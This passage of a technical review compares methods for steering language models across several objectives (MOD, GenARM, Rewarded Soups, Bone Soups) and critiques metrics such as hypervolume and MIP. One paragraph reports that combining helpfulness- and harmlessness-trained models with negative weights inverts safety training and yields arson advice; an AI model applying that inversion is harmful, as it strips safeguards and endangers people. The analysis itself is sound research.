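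MIP = (1/N) Σ_α (α₁q₁(α) + … + α_k q_k(α))

Consider four imaginary models, each tested with the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and put the reference point at (0, 0):

| Model | Outcomes for the three vectors | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | (8, 0), (4, 4), (0, 8) | 16 | 6.67 |
| Reversed | (0, 8), (4, 4), (8, 0) | 16 | 1.33 |
| Constant at 10 | (10, 10) every time | 100 | 10 |
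| Constant at 7 | (7, 7) every time | 49 | 7 |

For the responsive model, the boxes for (8, 0) and (0, 8) have no area, so only the 4 × 4 box counts. The model's MIP is (8 + 4 + 8)/3.

The model that returns (10, 10) whatever the user asks for easily beats the responsive model on both measures. That result is reasonable, because every user gets a higher weighted score from it. The model that always returns (7, 7) also wins on both measures, which is more of a problem because a user who cares about only one quality gets 7 from it and would get 8 from the responsive model.

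Hypervolume does not use the preference vectors at all, which is why the reversed model does as well as the responsive one. MIP does use them, but it mixes two things together. Since the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance,

MIP = Σ_i mean(α_i) · mean(q_i) + Σ_i cov(α_i, q_i)

The first sum depends on how good the outcomes are on average, and the second on whether each score rises with its own weight. The two sums are 4 and 2.67 for the responsive model, 4 and −2.67 for the reversed model, and 10 and 0 for the constant model at 10. A method can therefore raise its MIP by improving all its answers, with no gain in control. Lin and colleagues interpret a higher MIP as a closer match to the specified preferences, which is safe only if the first sum is about the same for the methods they compare.

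Average scores can also determine which model has the higher MIP in real results. Xie and colleagues' UniARM paper uses a prompt based on a sexist stereotype to show that UniARM follows the weights more smoothly than PARM. For example, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68 when the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.9. But the paper's eleven pairs of scores for that prompt give PARM the higher MIP, 6.32 against 5.25. Although UniARM has the larger covariance part (6.03 against 4.90), its MIP is lower because its average scores are lower. This comparison covers one prompt with one answer per weight vector, and UniARM had the higher MIP on the full test set.

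### Reference points and reward scales

The choice of reference point can change which method has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), a model that always returns (4.5, 4.5) has a hypervolume of 20.25, compared with 16 for the responsive model. Measured from (−2, −2), the responsive model has the larger hypervolume, 52 compared with 42.25, because its extreme outcomes now add area. Lin and colleagues define the reference point as z but do not give its value. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that hypervolume also favours the middle of the objective space, because moving a balanced outcome further out adds the most volume.

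MIP has a different weakness. The objective with the widest range of scores can dominate it. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and harmlessness from 0 to 10. A model that follows the weights perfectly might score (1, 0), (0.5, 5) and (0, 10), for a MIP of 4.58. A model that refuses every request, scoring (0, 10) each time, gets a MIP of 5. If we multiply the helpfulness scores by ten, the first model's MIP rises to 8.33 and the second's stays at 5. The same change multiplies every hypervolume by ten, provided that the reference point moves with the scores, so the ranking by hypervolume does not change.

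The safety experiments have this imbalance. On the prompt above, UniARM's helpfulness scores ran from −5.18 to 8.00 and its harmlessness scores from −22.87 to 19.00, a range about three times as wide. Harmlessness accounts for 77% of the covariance part of UniARM's MIP. A method could therefore gain a lot on this measure by controlling harmlessness well, even if it controlled helpfulness badly.

Percentage gains in MIP mean very little because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Lin and colleagues report a 223.8% gain, from 0.80 for GenARM, which combines separate reward models, to 2.59 for PARM. Adding 10 to every reward would reduce this to 17% without changing the answers.

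The numbers may not be very stable either. When Xie and colleagues reran GenARM on the same safety test for the UniARM paper, its hypervolume changed by less than 2%, but its MIP was 1.78, more than double the earlier figure. This moved GenARM from below Rewarded Soups, which averages the weights of separately trained models, to above it. The two papers used different maximum answer lengths, which may explain part of the change, and neither gives error ranges in its results tables.

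### Measures closer to control

De las Heras Molins and colleagues study reinforcement learning in general rather than language models, but they face the same problem that an agent can do well on the standard measures while ignoring the user's preferences. They consider *expected utility*, which assumes that each user gets whichever of the model's outcomes suits them best. The reversed model has an expected utility of 6.67 and a MIP of 1.33. The gap shows that it can produce the right outcomes but gives them to the wrong users. The constant models have no gap because each has only one outcome to give. They also consider the cosine similarity between weights and scores, which depends on the angle between them. With equal weights, scores of (8, 4) and (4, 8) have the same similarity, so this measure can't be used to identify which objective got too much.

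They propose their own measure, the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its score. It is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher score, and −1 if it always brings a lower one. They recommend Kendall's version when the score only has to rise with the weight, and Spearman's when it should also rise roughly in proportion. However, both versions use only the order of the scores, so they need to be read alongside the range of the scores. If helpfulness rose from 5.00 to 5.01 as its weight went from 0 to 1, both correlations could be perfect, though no user would notice the difference.

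Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, a paper from a different group to UniARM's, use a stricter test. Their method blends the weights of several trained models, and they call control the most important aspect of the task. They compare every pair of preference vectors α and α′ and define

C = share of pairs for which sign(α_i − α′_i) = sign(q_i(α) − q_i(α′)) for every objective i

The responsive model scores 1, while the constant and reversed models score 0. C therefore cannot distinguish a model that ignores the user from one that does the opposite of what the user asks, whereas a rank correlation can. On the stereotype prompt, UniARM's scores satisfy the condition for 48 of the 55 pairs and PARM's for 43, the reverse of their order on MIP.

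The Bone Soup experiments show a similar reversal across a whole test set. On a summarisation task, Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt, had the best hypervolume (1.23) and inner product (2.03) of four methods. But its C was only 0.82, while the other three scored 1.00. Those three had hypervolumes between 0.61 and 1.12, so C does not distinguish between methods that all get the order right.

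C works less well with three objectives. Suppose the only possible answers score (3, 0, 4) and (2, 10, 0). The first has the higher weighted sum with weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the second does with weights of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The weight on the first objective doubles but its score falls from 3 to 2, even though the model made the best choice both times. C penalises this, and a rank correlation would too. C also handles ties poorly, because when two weight vectors give an objective the same weight, it requires the objective's scores to be exactly equal, and they almost never are.

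In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues also report three measures of the shape of the front:

- The *length of the front* is the number of outcomes that no other outcome dominates.
- *Sparsity* is the average squared distance between the outcomes for neighbouring preference vectors, where lower values mean smoother changes.
- *Spacing* is the standard deviation of each outcome's distance from its nearest neighbour, where lower values mean a more even spread.

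They treat these as secondary, partly because a better front often covers more ground and so has higher sparsity and spacing. This caution is sensible because the constant models have zero sparsity and spacing, the best possible value for both.

### Two test beds

Much of the evidence about sharing parameters between objectives comes from two set-ups, which the PARM and UniARM papers both use.

| | Safety alignment | Helpful assistant |
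|---|---|---|
| Data | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | HH-RLHF |
| Training / validation / test items | 8,000 / 500 / 1,500 | 10,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Objectives | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour |
| Frozen base model | Alpaca-7B, with Alpaca-65B in a second test | Llama-2-7B-Chat for PARM, Tulu-2-13B for UniARM |
| Model that steers it | Built from Alpaca-7B | Built from TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat for PARM, Tulu-2-7B for UniARM |
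| Preference vectors | 11 | 36 |

The 11 safety vectors run from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The prompts are red-teaming questions, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The test therefore measures how a model behaves when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and it provides little evidence about ordinary requests.

For the helpful assistant, Lin and colleagues chose 36 preference vectors, 30 of which give zero weight to at least one of the three objectives. The averages therefore depend mostly on vectors that ignore an objective. The grid is also a poor fit for C, because in at least 165 of its 630 pairs both vectors give zero weight to the same objective, and each of these pairs counts as a failure under C unless the scores on that objective match exactly. Hypervolumes from the PARM and UniARM papers cannot be compared on this task because the papers used different models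 and answer lengths. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12 in its own paper and 119.16 in UniARM's.

Reward models grade the answers in both set-ups, and some also supply the training labels. Xie and colleagues report using reward models to label pairs of responses for training UniARM. The safety data already include a label for each quality, but UniARM also trains on an overall label for each preference vector, computed from the reward models' weighted scores. HH-RLHF has no humour labels, so the humour reward model presumably provided them in both papers. When the same reward model labels the training data and grades the answers, a method that learns the reward model's mistakes gets higher scores for them. Lee and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen, since the yogurt refusals looked worse under reward models not used in training.

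The scorers are often wrong. The *Bone Soups* experiments took their helpful-assistant scorers from the same earlier work as the PARM experiments. Xie and colleagues report that the GPT-2 scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with the recorded preference on about 73% and 74% of test pairs, respectively. The humour scorer is a small classifier trained to separate jokes from other text. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge for a question-answering task, but they list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

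The language models also date from 2023 or early 2024, and only Alpaca-65B has more than 13 billion parameters. Both papers found the same ranking of methods with Alpaca-65B as with Alpaca-7B, which is some evidence that the results do not depend on size alone. But the two models belong to the same family, and the steering model still had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current models that follow detailed instructions much better.

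## Separate reward models combined during generation

PARM steers the base model with one reward model for all objectives. An older approach trains a separate model for each objective and combines their predictions during generation. Under certain conditions, the combination is exactly the model that training on the weighted sum would produce, even though none of the separate models was trained to balance one objective against another.

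### The product formula

Suppose developers train k models from the same reference model, each on its own reward r_i and all with the same β. If training works perfectly, each model has the closed form given earlier:

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x)

Now raise each model's probability to the power of its weight α_i and multiply the results. The weights sum to one, so the powers of π_ref combine into π_ref itself, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

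Π_i π_i(y|x)^α_i ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ_i α_i r_i(x, y)/β)

The constants Z_i(x) depend only on the prompt, so they disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and build multi-objective decoding (MOD) on it.

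In the fraud example, the model trained only for helpfulness refuses 8% of the time and the one trained only for harmlessness refuses 65% of the time. Combining them with equal weights, by multiplying the square roots of their probabilities and rescaling, gives a refusal rate of 29%, the same as training on the equally weighted rewards.

The formula can also find compromises that neither model favours. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model, β is 1, and the answers have the following scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

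| Answer | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Product with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 72% | 1% | 21% |
| (0, 4) | 1% | 72% | 21% |
| (3, 3) | 27% | 27% | 58% |

The compromise becomes the most common answer because it has a reasonable probability under both models, while each extreme answer is very unlikely under one of them. Picking one of the two models at random and sampling from it would produce the compromise only 27% of the time.

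A weighted sum has no term for interactions between objectives, so training the models separately omits nothing that the sum contains. Any association or trade-off between the scores enters the calculation when both models assign probabilities to the same answers.

### When the premises hold

The formula assumes that the user wants the highest weighted sum, which is false for someone with non-additive values. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) drops the fixed weights and treats each step of generation as a max-min game that aims to raise the lowest-scoring objective as high as possible. But the game uses expected rewards, so it would still favour an even mix of answers scoring (9, 1) and (1, 9) on two objectives, which averages (5, 5), over an answer scoring (5, 4). A user who judges each answer by its lower score would prefer the (5, 4) answer.

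The formula also requires every model to be exactly optimal for its reward, because it recovers the rewards from the models' probabilities, including those of answers the models almost never give. Shi and colleagues show how this can fail with models trained without any penalty for leaving the reference model. In their example, the four possible answers have scores of (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (½, ½). One model always gives (1, −1) and the other always gives (−1, 1). With equal weights the best answer is (½, ½), but both models give it and (0, 0) a probability of zero, so no method that uses only these two models can determine which of the two unused answers is better.

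The KL penalty prevents this by keeping the probability of every answer above zero, provided that its probability under the reference model is also above zero. But some of these probabilities can be very small. If β is 0.1 and the four answers are equally likely under the reference model, then for each time a specialist produces (½, ½), it produces its most likely answer about 150 times. For (0, 0), the ratio is about 1 to 22,000. Training that samples a few thousand answers may never sample (0, 0), so it provides little opportunity to get that probability right.

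Shi and colleagues bound how much errors in the individual models can worsen the combined model. Let L be the largest error in any model's log-probability for any answer, and let C limit how far the reference model diverges from both the trained models and their ideal versions. The combined model falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2 · exp(C) · L, measured in units of β. The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. Before rescaling, the product's log-probabilities are off by at most L, and rescaling adds at most another L, so the shortfall is at most 2L.

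Even the tighter bound allows large errors for long answers. If a model overstates the probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 5%, the log-probability of the whole answer is off by nearly 10. Such errors may partly cancel in practice, but the bound must hold in the worst case.

Shi and colleagues also tried combining models whose training they had deliberately stopped early. They used DPO to train three versions of Mistral-7B, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and combined them with equal weights. The combination outscored each model on the quality that model was trained for, with 67.29 on helpfulness against 66.74 for the helpfulness model and similarly small gains on complexity and verbosity. When they replaced the KL penalty with other measures of divergence, the combination's average rating was higher than the best single model's in one case and lower in two.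 The results suggest that combining imperfect models can work well, but these three objectives may be fairly compatible, and errors could do more harm when objectives conflict.

### Matching the reference model and the scales

If the models were trained with different values of β, multiplying them changes the weights on their rewards. Each reward enters the exponent as α_i r_i/β_i, so a model trained with a smaller β has more influence. For example, Xu and colleagues trained DPO models for a weight-averaging baseline, using a β of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. If both models were optimal and a developer multiplied them with equal weights, harmlessness would receive 91% of the weight.

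This mismatch can be corrected if the values of β are known. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that raising the ratio π_i/π_ref to a power has the same effect as changing β. To reach a common β, the exponent on each π_i should be α_i β_i/β, and the exponent on π_ref should make all the exponents sum to one. In the example, equal weights and a target β of 0.1 would give exponents of 0.5 for the helpfulness model, 0.05 for the harmlessness model and 0.45 for the reference model. The correction does not make the reward scales comparable.

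When the reference models differ, the product contains a blend of them in proportions set by α. Changing the weight on an objective then changes how much each reference model contributes to general knowledge and writing style, so weights meant to express the user's preferences also affect the model's overall abilities.

### Choosing one token at a time

The product formula applies to complete answers. *MAVIS* (2025) describes applying it directly as theoretically correct but computationally infeasible, because the calculation covers every possible sequence of tokens. Practical methods instead multiply the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale the results, choose a token and repeat. This usually produces a different distribution over answers than the formula does.

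Consider two models that write answers of two tokens, each of which is A or B. Both start with A half the time. After A, Model 1 continues with A 90% of the time and Model 2 continues with A 10% of the time. After B, both models choose A and B equally often. With equal weights, the results are:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Exact combination | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 45% | 5% | 18.75% | 25% |
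| AB | 5% | 45% | 18.75% | 25% |
| BA | 25% | 25% | 31.25% | 25% |
| BB | 25% | 25% | 31.25% | 25% |

The exact combination multiplies the two models' probabilities for each whole answer and takes the square root. This gives 0.15 for AA and AB and 0.25 for BA and BB. These values sum to 0.8, so after rescaling the answer starts with A 37.5% of the time. Token-by-token combination starts with A 50% of the time, because both models give A a 50% probability as the first token, and those first-token probabilities don't reflect how the models differ on the second token.

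In general, the exact combination gives an opening token a the probability

π(a|x) ∝ [Π_i π_i(a|x)^α_i] · O(a), where O(a) = Σ_z Π_i π_i(z|x, a)^α_i

Here z runs over all possible continuations. O(a) measures how similar the models' probabilities for the continuations are after a. It equals 1 when every model with a positive weight assigns the same probabilities, and it is smaller when the probabilities differ. In the example, O is 0.6 after A and 1 after B. Token-by-token combination leaves out O, so it can choose tokens that the exact combination would tend to avoid because the models' probabilities differ after them.

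Real answers are much longer, so small disagreements can accumulate. If the overlap at each step is 0.99 whatever the previous tokens were, O falls to about 0.13 over 200 tokens. In the fraud example, both models might begin with "Insurance companies", but one would go on to explain how to deceive the companies and the other how they catch fraud. After another opening, both models might give advice about genuine claims. Only the exact combination fully accounts for how much the models would agree after each opening.

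If all four answers in the two-token example are equally likely under the reference model, token-by-token combination reproduces the reference model exactly, so it gains nothing from the two trained models. The exact combination improves the objective by about 0.03β, which is the loss from combining token by token. This loss is small only because the example is short and the disagreement affects just one token.

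Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the approximation can work well. They combined one aligned model with its reference model token by token to imitate different values of β, then compared the results with models retrained at those values. On Reddit summarisation, judged by a language model, the combined and retrained models performed similarly across a twentyfold range of β. However, this experiment used a single reward, and two specialists trained for conflicting objectives may differ more in how they continue an answer than an aligned model and its reference model do.

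### Can value models look ahead?

One response is to train a *value model*, which predicts how good a finished answer will be from the part written so far. *MAVIS* learns a separate token-level value model for each objective. To save time, it considers only the tokens most probable under the reference model. But predicting the value for each objective separately does not necessarily reveal a conflict between the objectives.

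To see why, take the two-token example with β = 1 and equal probabilities under the reference model. The models' probabilities imply the following rewards:

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| AB | −1.61 | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimal value model for Reward 1 is calculated as if the rest of the answer will be generated for Reward 1, so its value for A is based mostly on the answer AA. With the KL penalty included, its values for A and B are equal. The values for Reward 2 are also equal, but there the value for A is based mostly on AB. Adding the two models' values gives a tie, so the combination again starts with A half the time. The values are correct for each objective alone, but they are based on incompatible continuations.

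*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* defines value differently, as the average reward if the reference model finishes the answer. These values can be added because they are all based on the same model's continuations. In the example, both objectives have a value of −0.51 after A and 0 after B. Weighting each opening by the exponential of its average value gives A a probability of 37.5%, which is exactly right because AA and AB have the same average reward. In longer answers, the reference model may continue differently from the combined model, and the values would then be only approximate.

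### Multi-objective decoding

MOD applies the product formula without value models. It works as follows:

1. Developers train one language model per objective, starting from the same reference model.
2. The user supplies a preference vector.
3. Every model reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives each possible next token a log-probability.
4. The system multiplies these log-probabilities by the user's weights and adds them up.
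5. It appends the token with the highest total and returns to step 3 until the answer is complete.

MOD can therefore handle new preference vectors without retraining. The models can have different architectures, but they need the same tokeniser so that they divide text into the same tokens. However, every model has to run for every token. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by using low-rank adapters, or spread the models across several machines.

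MOD picks the most probable token rather than sampling, so it needs a guarantee about the single best answer. Shi and colleagues prove that the complete answer with the highest product also has the highest probability under the reference model among all answers that reach a certain weighted reward. The proof sets that reward level to whatever the chosen answer achieves, so the user cannot specify it in advance. The theorem also does not cover the token-by-token search that MOD uses in practice, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that may reduce performance.

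Finding the best sequence one token at a time is difficult even with a single model. In simulations in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), a decoding method with lookahead was still wrong about 10% of the time on short sequences with sharply peaked probabilities. MOD's algorithm can track several partial answers at once, but its main experiments tracked only one.

Shi and colleagues tested MOD on Llama-2-7B models trained with reinforcement learning. On Reddit summarisation, with summary quality and faithfulness as the objectives, MOD generally produced a better front than weight averaging or joint training, which retrains a model on each weighted sum. A perfect jointly trained model would do at least as well as MOD on the objective that both are meant to optimise, so the result probably reflects imperfect training. On dialogue, MOD beat weight averaging for each pair of objectives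 but did worse than joint training on harmlessness and humour. This may be because joint training scores complete answers on both rewards, so the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to conflict. Errors in the separately trained models could also explain the difference, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The best-known result is a 12.8% improvement over weight averaging when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour have equal weights. The detailed scores are less impressive:

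| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weight averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Trained only for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained only for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained only for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

The 12.8% is a difference of 0.05 on a scale with an arbitrary zero, so the percentage means little. Weight averaging scores higher on helpfulness, while MOD scores higher on harmlessness and humor. Across ten settings that gave some weight to all three objectives, MOD had the higher weighted score in seven. Weight averaging scored higher in the other three, all of which put at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness.

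The humour model was trained for only one of the three objectives, but its equally weighted score is higher than that of either MOD or weight averaging. In each of the ten weight settings, at least one single-objective model beats both methods on the weighted score. A user who cares only about these rewards, and treats the weights as exchange rates between them, would therefore do better to choose the right single-objective model.

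The result is consistent with the product formula, which maximises the weighted reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. When the specialists shift the output in different directions, much of their effect cancels, so the combination may stay closer to the reference model and earn a lower reward. Shi and colleagues could not measure this distance directly, because MOD does not define a distribution to sample from. MOD's combinations are also more balanced than the specialists, with positive scores on all three objectives. This may suit a user who treats the weights as proportions.

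These scores come from the same reward models that Shi and colleagues used for training, so they may overstate the quality of all the methods. Still, MOD did respond to the weights. In the three-objective test, its helpfulness score rose from 0.15 with equal weights to 1.60 with 80% of the weight on helpfulness.

MOD also accepts negative weights, and using them shows that a model trained to be harmless contains information about how to be harmful. Shi and colleagues combined an Alpaca-7B model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness. When they changed the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the system gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could do the same without further training.

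### Combining models with different starting points

Shi and colleagues also combined three models from the Tülu 2 family that break the premise of a shared reference model. One was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on coding examples, while the other two had 13 billion parameters and were trained on preferences, one for safety and one for general quality. Shi and colleagues tested the combinations on coding, reasoning, mathematics and toxicity:

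| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues report that the last combination improves on the coding model by 7.9% to 33.3% on the three ability tests. The largest gain is in mathematics, where the coding model is the weakest of the three models and the combination still scores below the other two. The gains in reasoning and coding are more notable because the combination beats all three original models on both.

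The nearly equal combination has the best reasoning score but is worse at coding than any of the models it combines. The product formula does not predict either result, since the models have different starting points and none was trained on the test scores. Combining such models can be useful, but the weights have to be tested rather than assumed to reflect the user's priorities.

### GenARM

MOD trains complete language models to write answers. Xu and colleagues' GenARM instead trains one autoregressive reward model for each objective and uses them to steer a frozen base model. Each ARM learns from preference pairs on one dimension, without reference to the base model. With several objectives, the token-level rule given earlier becomes

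π(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_base(y_t | x, y_<t) · Π_i π_r,i(y_t | x, y_<t)^(α_i/β)

Suppose the earlier example of the fraud answer's opening word uses a helpfulness ARM as well as the harmlessness ARM, and the helpfulness ARM gives "There" a probability of 0.7 and "You" 0.3. With the two ARMs weighted equally and β = 1, "You" opens the answer 33% of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 gives the ARMs more influence and raises the figure to 49%.

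Developers can add an objective by training another autoregressive reward model (ARM), without changing the existing ones. Xu and colleagues found that training an ARM took about 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model on the same data.

GenARM's theoretical guarantee, described earlier, is that an ARM can represent any preferences between complete answers. Xu and colleagues also prove that there is only one way to write those preferences as log-probabilities, but neither result makes token-by-token generation exact. MOD reproduces a specialist's probabilities when that specialist has all the weight, whereas GenARM always multiplies an ARM's probabilities by the base model's. The ARM and the base model may favor different later tokens, so the problem of looking ahead arises even with one objective.

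Xu and colleagues also interpret an ARM's score for a token as accounting for future rewards. This interpretation assumes that people choose between answers differently than the Bradley-Terry model describes. It also applies to the best continuation under that ARM's reward, which may differ from the continuation that the base model and several ARMs produce together.

The scales of the ARMs needed adjustment in practice. The training loss multiplies an ARM's log-probabilities by a constant β_r before comparing two answers. Xu and colleagues set β_r to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. If both ARMs fitted their data perfectly, a given difference in Bradley-Terry reward would produce a log-probability difference 50 times as large in the harmlessness ARM as in the helpfulness ARM. The harmlessness ARM should therefore have needed a smaller coefficient during generation, but Xu and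 colleagues used a larger one. One pass through the training data probably left the harmlessness ARM far from its theoretical optimum. The coefficients are best treated as settings to tune, and equal values do not imply equal priorities.

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM with Alpaca-7B as the base model. GPT-4 compared GenARM's answers with the unsteered model's on 500 prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with instructions to ignore one when judging the other. GenARM achieved a better front than weight averaging and performed about as well as joint training with reinforcement learning. Using GPT-4 as the judge avoids MOD's problem of grading answers with the reward models used in training. However, GenARM's coefficients, unlike those for weight averaging, did not have to sum to one, so some of its advantage may come from a wider choice of settings.

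In one example, the models were asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A DPO model trained for helpfulness gave instructions, while one trained for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal coefficients gave a compromise response that warned against impersonation and suggested a parody account instead.

The same 7-billion-parameter ARMs could also steer Alpaca-65B towards either objective. Xu and colleagues compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so their results show that the method can control a larger model, but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

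MOD and GenARM became starting points for later work partly because the computation they require grows with the number of objectives. For three objectives, MOD runs three models for every token and GenARM runs four, including the base model. Weight averaging merges the specialists into one model before generation. PARM, which Lin and colleagues compared directly with GenARM, replaces the separate ARMs with a single one.

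## Averaging the weights of separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the weight-averaging method known as Rewarded Soups. It fine-tunes one copy of a pre-trained model for each reward and then averages the copies' parameters:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_kθ_k

Here θ_i contains every parameter of the model trained on reward i, and the coefficients λ_i are non-negative and sum to one. The simplest choice is to set λ equal to the preference vector α. Developers can also try several values of λ and keep the one that scores best on validation data. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single specialist, and a new preference vector requires a new average but no further training.

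### Why the average still works

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. This does happen with networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues argue that a shared pre-trained starting point prevents it, because the fine-tuned copies stay close together. Their condition, *linear mode connectivity*, applies to every reward R_j:

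R_j(Σ_i λ_iθ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i R_j(θ_i)

The right-hand side is the average score a developer would get by picking specialist i with probability λ_i for each request. An averaged model that meets the condition has therefore not collapsed, but it can still be a poor compromise. A second, stronger hypothesis in the same paper is that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front.

When the specialists are close together, averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between them. In a language model, averaging the logits (the raw scores that determine the next token's probabilities) amounts to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, which is MOD's token-by-token rule. Rewarded Soups can then approximate MOD with less computation, though it also cannot look ahead. But Shi and colleagues showed that the best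 policy for a weighted sum need not lie among the weight averages. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues also found that averaging outputs worked better than averaging parameters, though it doubled the computation needed to run the system.

The text experiments in Rewarded Soups used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and answers of only 16 to 32 tokens. The summarisation experiments used one reward for completeness and one for factuality, and compared weight averaging with joint training on many different weighted sums of the two. The score was the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on Reuters news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for joint training. Two training runs therefore did about as well as a whole series of them. For technical questions, film reviews and general assistance, however, the reward models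 all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so those tests provide little evidence about objectives that conflict.

Averaging did worse when the rewards had less in common. In captioning, fine-tuning on METEOR lowered the scores on the other metrics, and joint training beat averaging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. With a different pair of metrics, adding a jointly trained model to the average improved the Pareto front, so averaging only the two single-metric models had missed some better trade-offs.

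### When averaging is exact

To see what averaging can miss, suppose that each reward falls off quadratically around its specialist:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − (θ − θ_i)ᵀH_i(θ − θ_i)

The matrix H_i describes the reward's curvature, or how quickly the score drops as the parameters move away from θ_i in each direction. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives the joint optimum:

θ* = (Σ_i α_iH_i)⁻¹ Σ_i α_iH_iθ_i

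If every reward has the same curvature, the matrices cancel and θ* is exactly the average with λ = α. If the curvatures differ only by a constant factor (H_i = η_iH), θ* is still an average, but with λ_i proportional to α_iη_i. For example, if the second of two rewards has four times the curvature of the first in every direction, a user who weights the rewards equally needs an average that gives the second model 80% of the weight. In other cases, θ* may not be an average of the specialists.

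The scale of a reward matters here too. Multiplying a reward by four makes it four times as sensitive without moving its maximum. This changes the weighted sum, but Rewarded Soups with λ = α still gives the same model if each specialist reaches its reward's maximum.

In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

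r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), where each one's own reward is zero. When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best model is (2, −0.6), where the rewards are −3.56 and −1.64, averaging −2.6. Averaging the specialists gives (2, 0), where the rewards are −2 and −5, averaging −3.5.

The error is entirely in y. Both rewards are equally sensitive to x, so the midpoint is right for x. But r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁, so the best value of y is closer to the second specialist's. The specialists' positions do not reflect this difference in sensitivity. If the 4 in r₂ were a 1, both specialists would be where they are now, but (2, 0) would be the best model, so no rule that uses only α and the two specialists can be right in both cases.

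Tuning λ on validation data recovers part of the loss. The best average puts 5/7 of the weight on the second specialist and gives a value of about −2.86. It cannot reach −2.6, because that requires a coefficient on the second specialist of 1/2 for x and 4/5 for y, and λ applies the same coefficient to both. For two rewards, Rame and colleagues derive an upper limit on this gap that depends on how much the rewards' sensitivities differ. In the example, the limit is 0.62 and the actual gap is 0.26. They suggest giving each parameter its own coefficient based on estimated curvature, but curvature is difficult to estimate for billions of parameters. PARM avoids merging by training one adapter that the preference vector adjusts.

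The example also shows that linear mode connectivity guarantees little. Picking a specialist at random would give average rewards of −4 and −10, so the model at (2, 0) easily meets the condition, yet it falls 0.9 short of the optimum.

### Training on mixtures of rewards

Bone Soup, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, trains each model on a mixture in which one reward dominates. If the dominant reward has a share m, the others split the remaining 1 − m equally. The shares form a matrix B, whose column i holds the weights used to train model i. For two objectives,

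B = [m, 1 − m; 1 − m, m]

where the semicolon separates the rows. When a user supplies α, the system looks for coefficients λ that blend the training mixtures into the requested one. This means solving Bλ = α, so λ = B⁻¹α. Rewarded Soups with λ = α is the special case m = 1.

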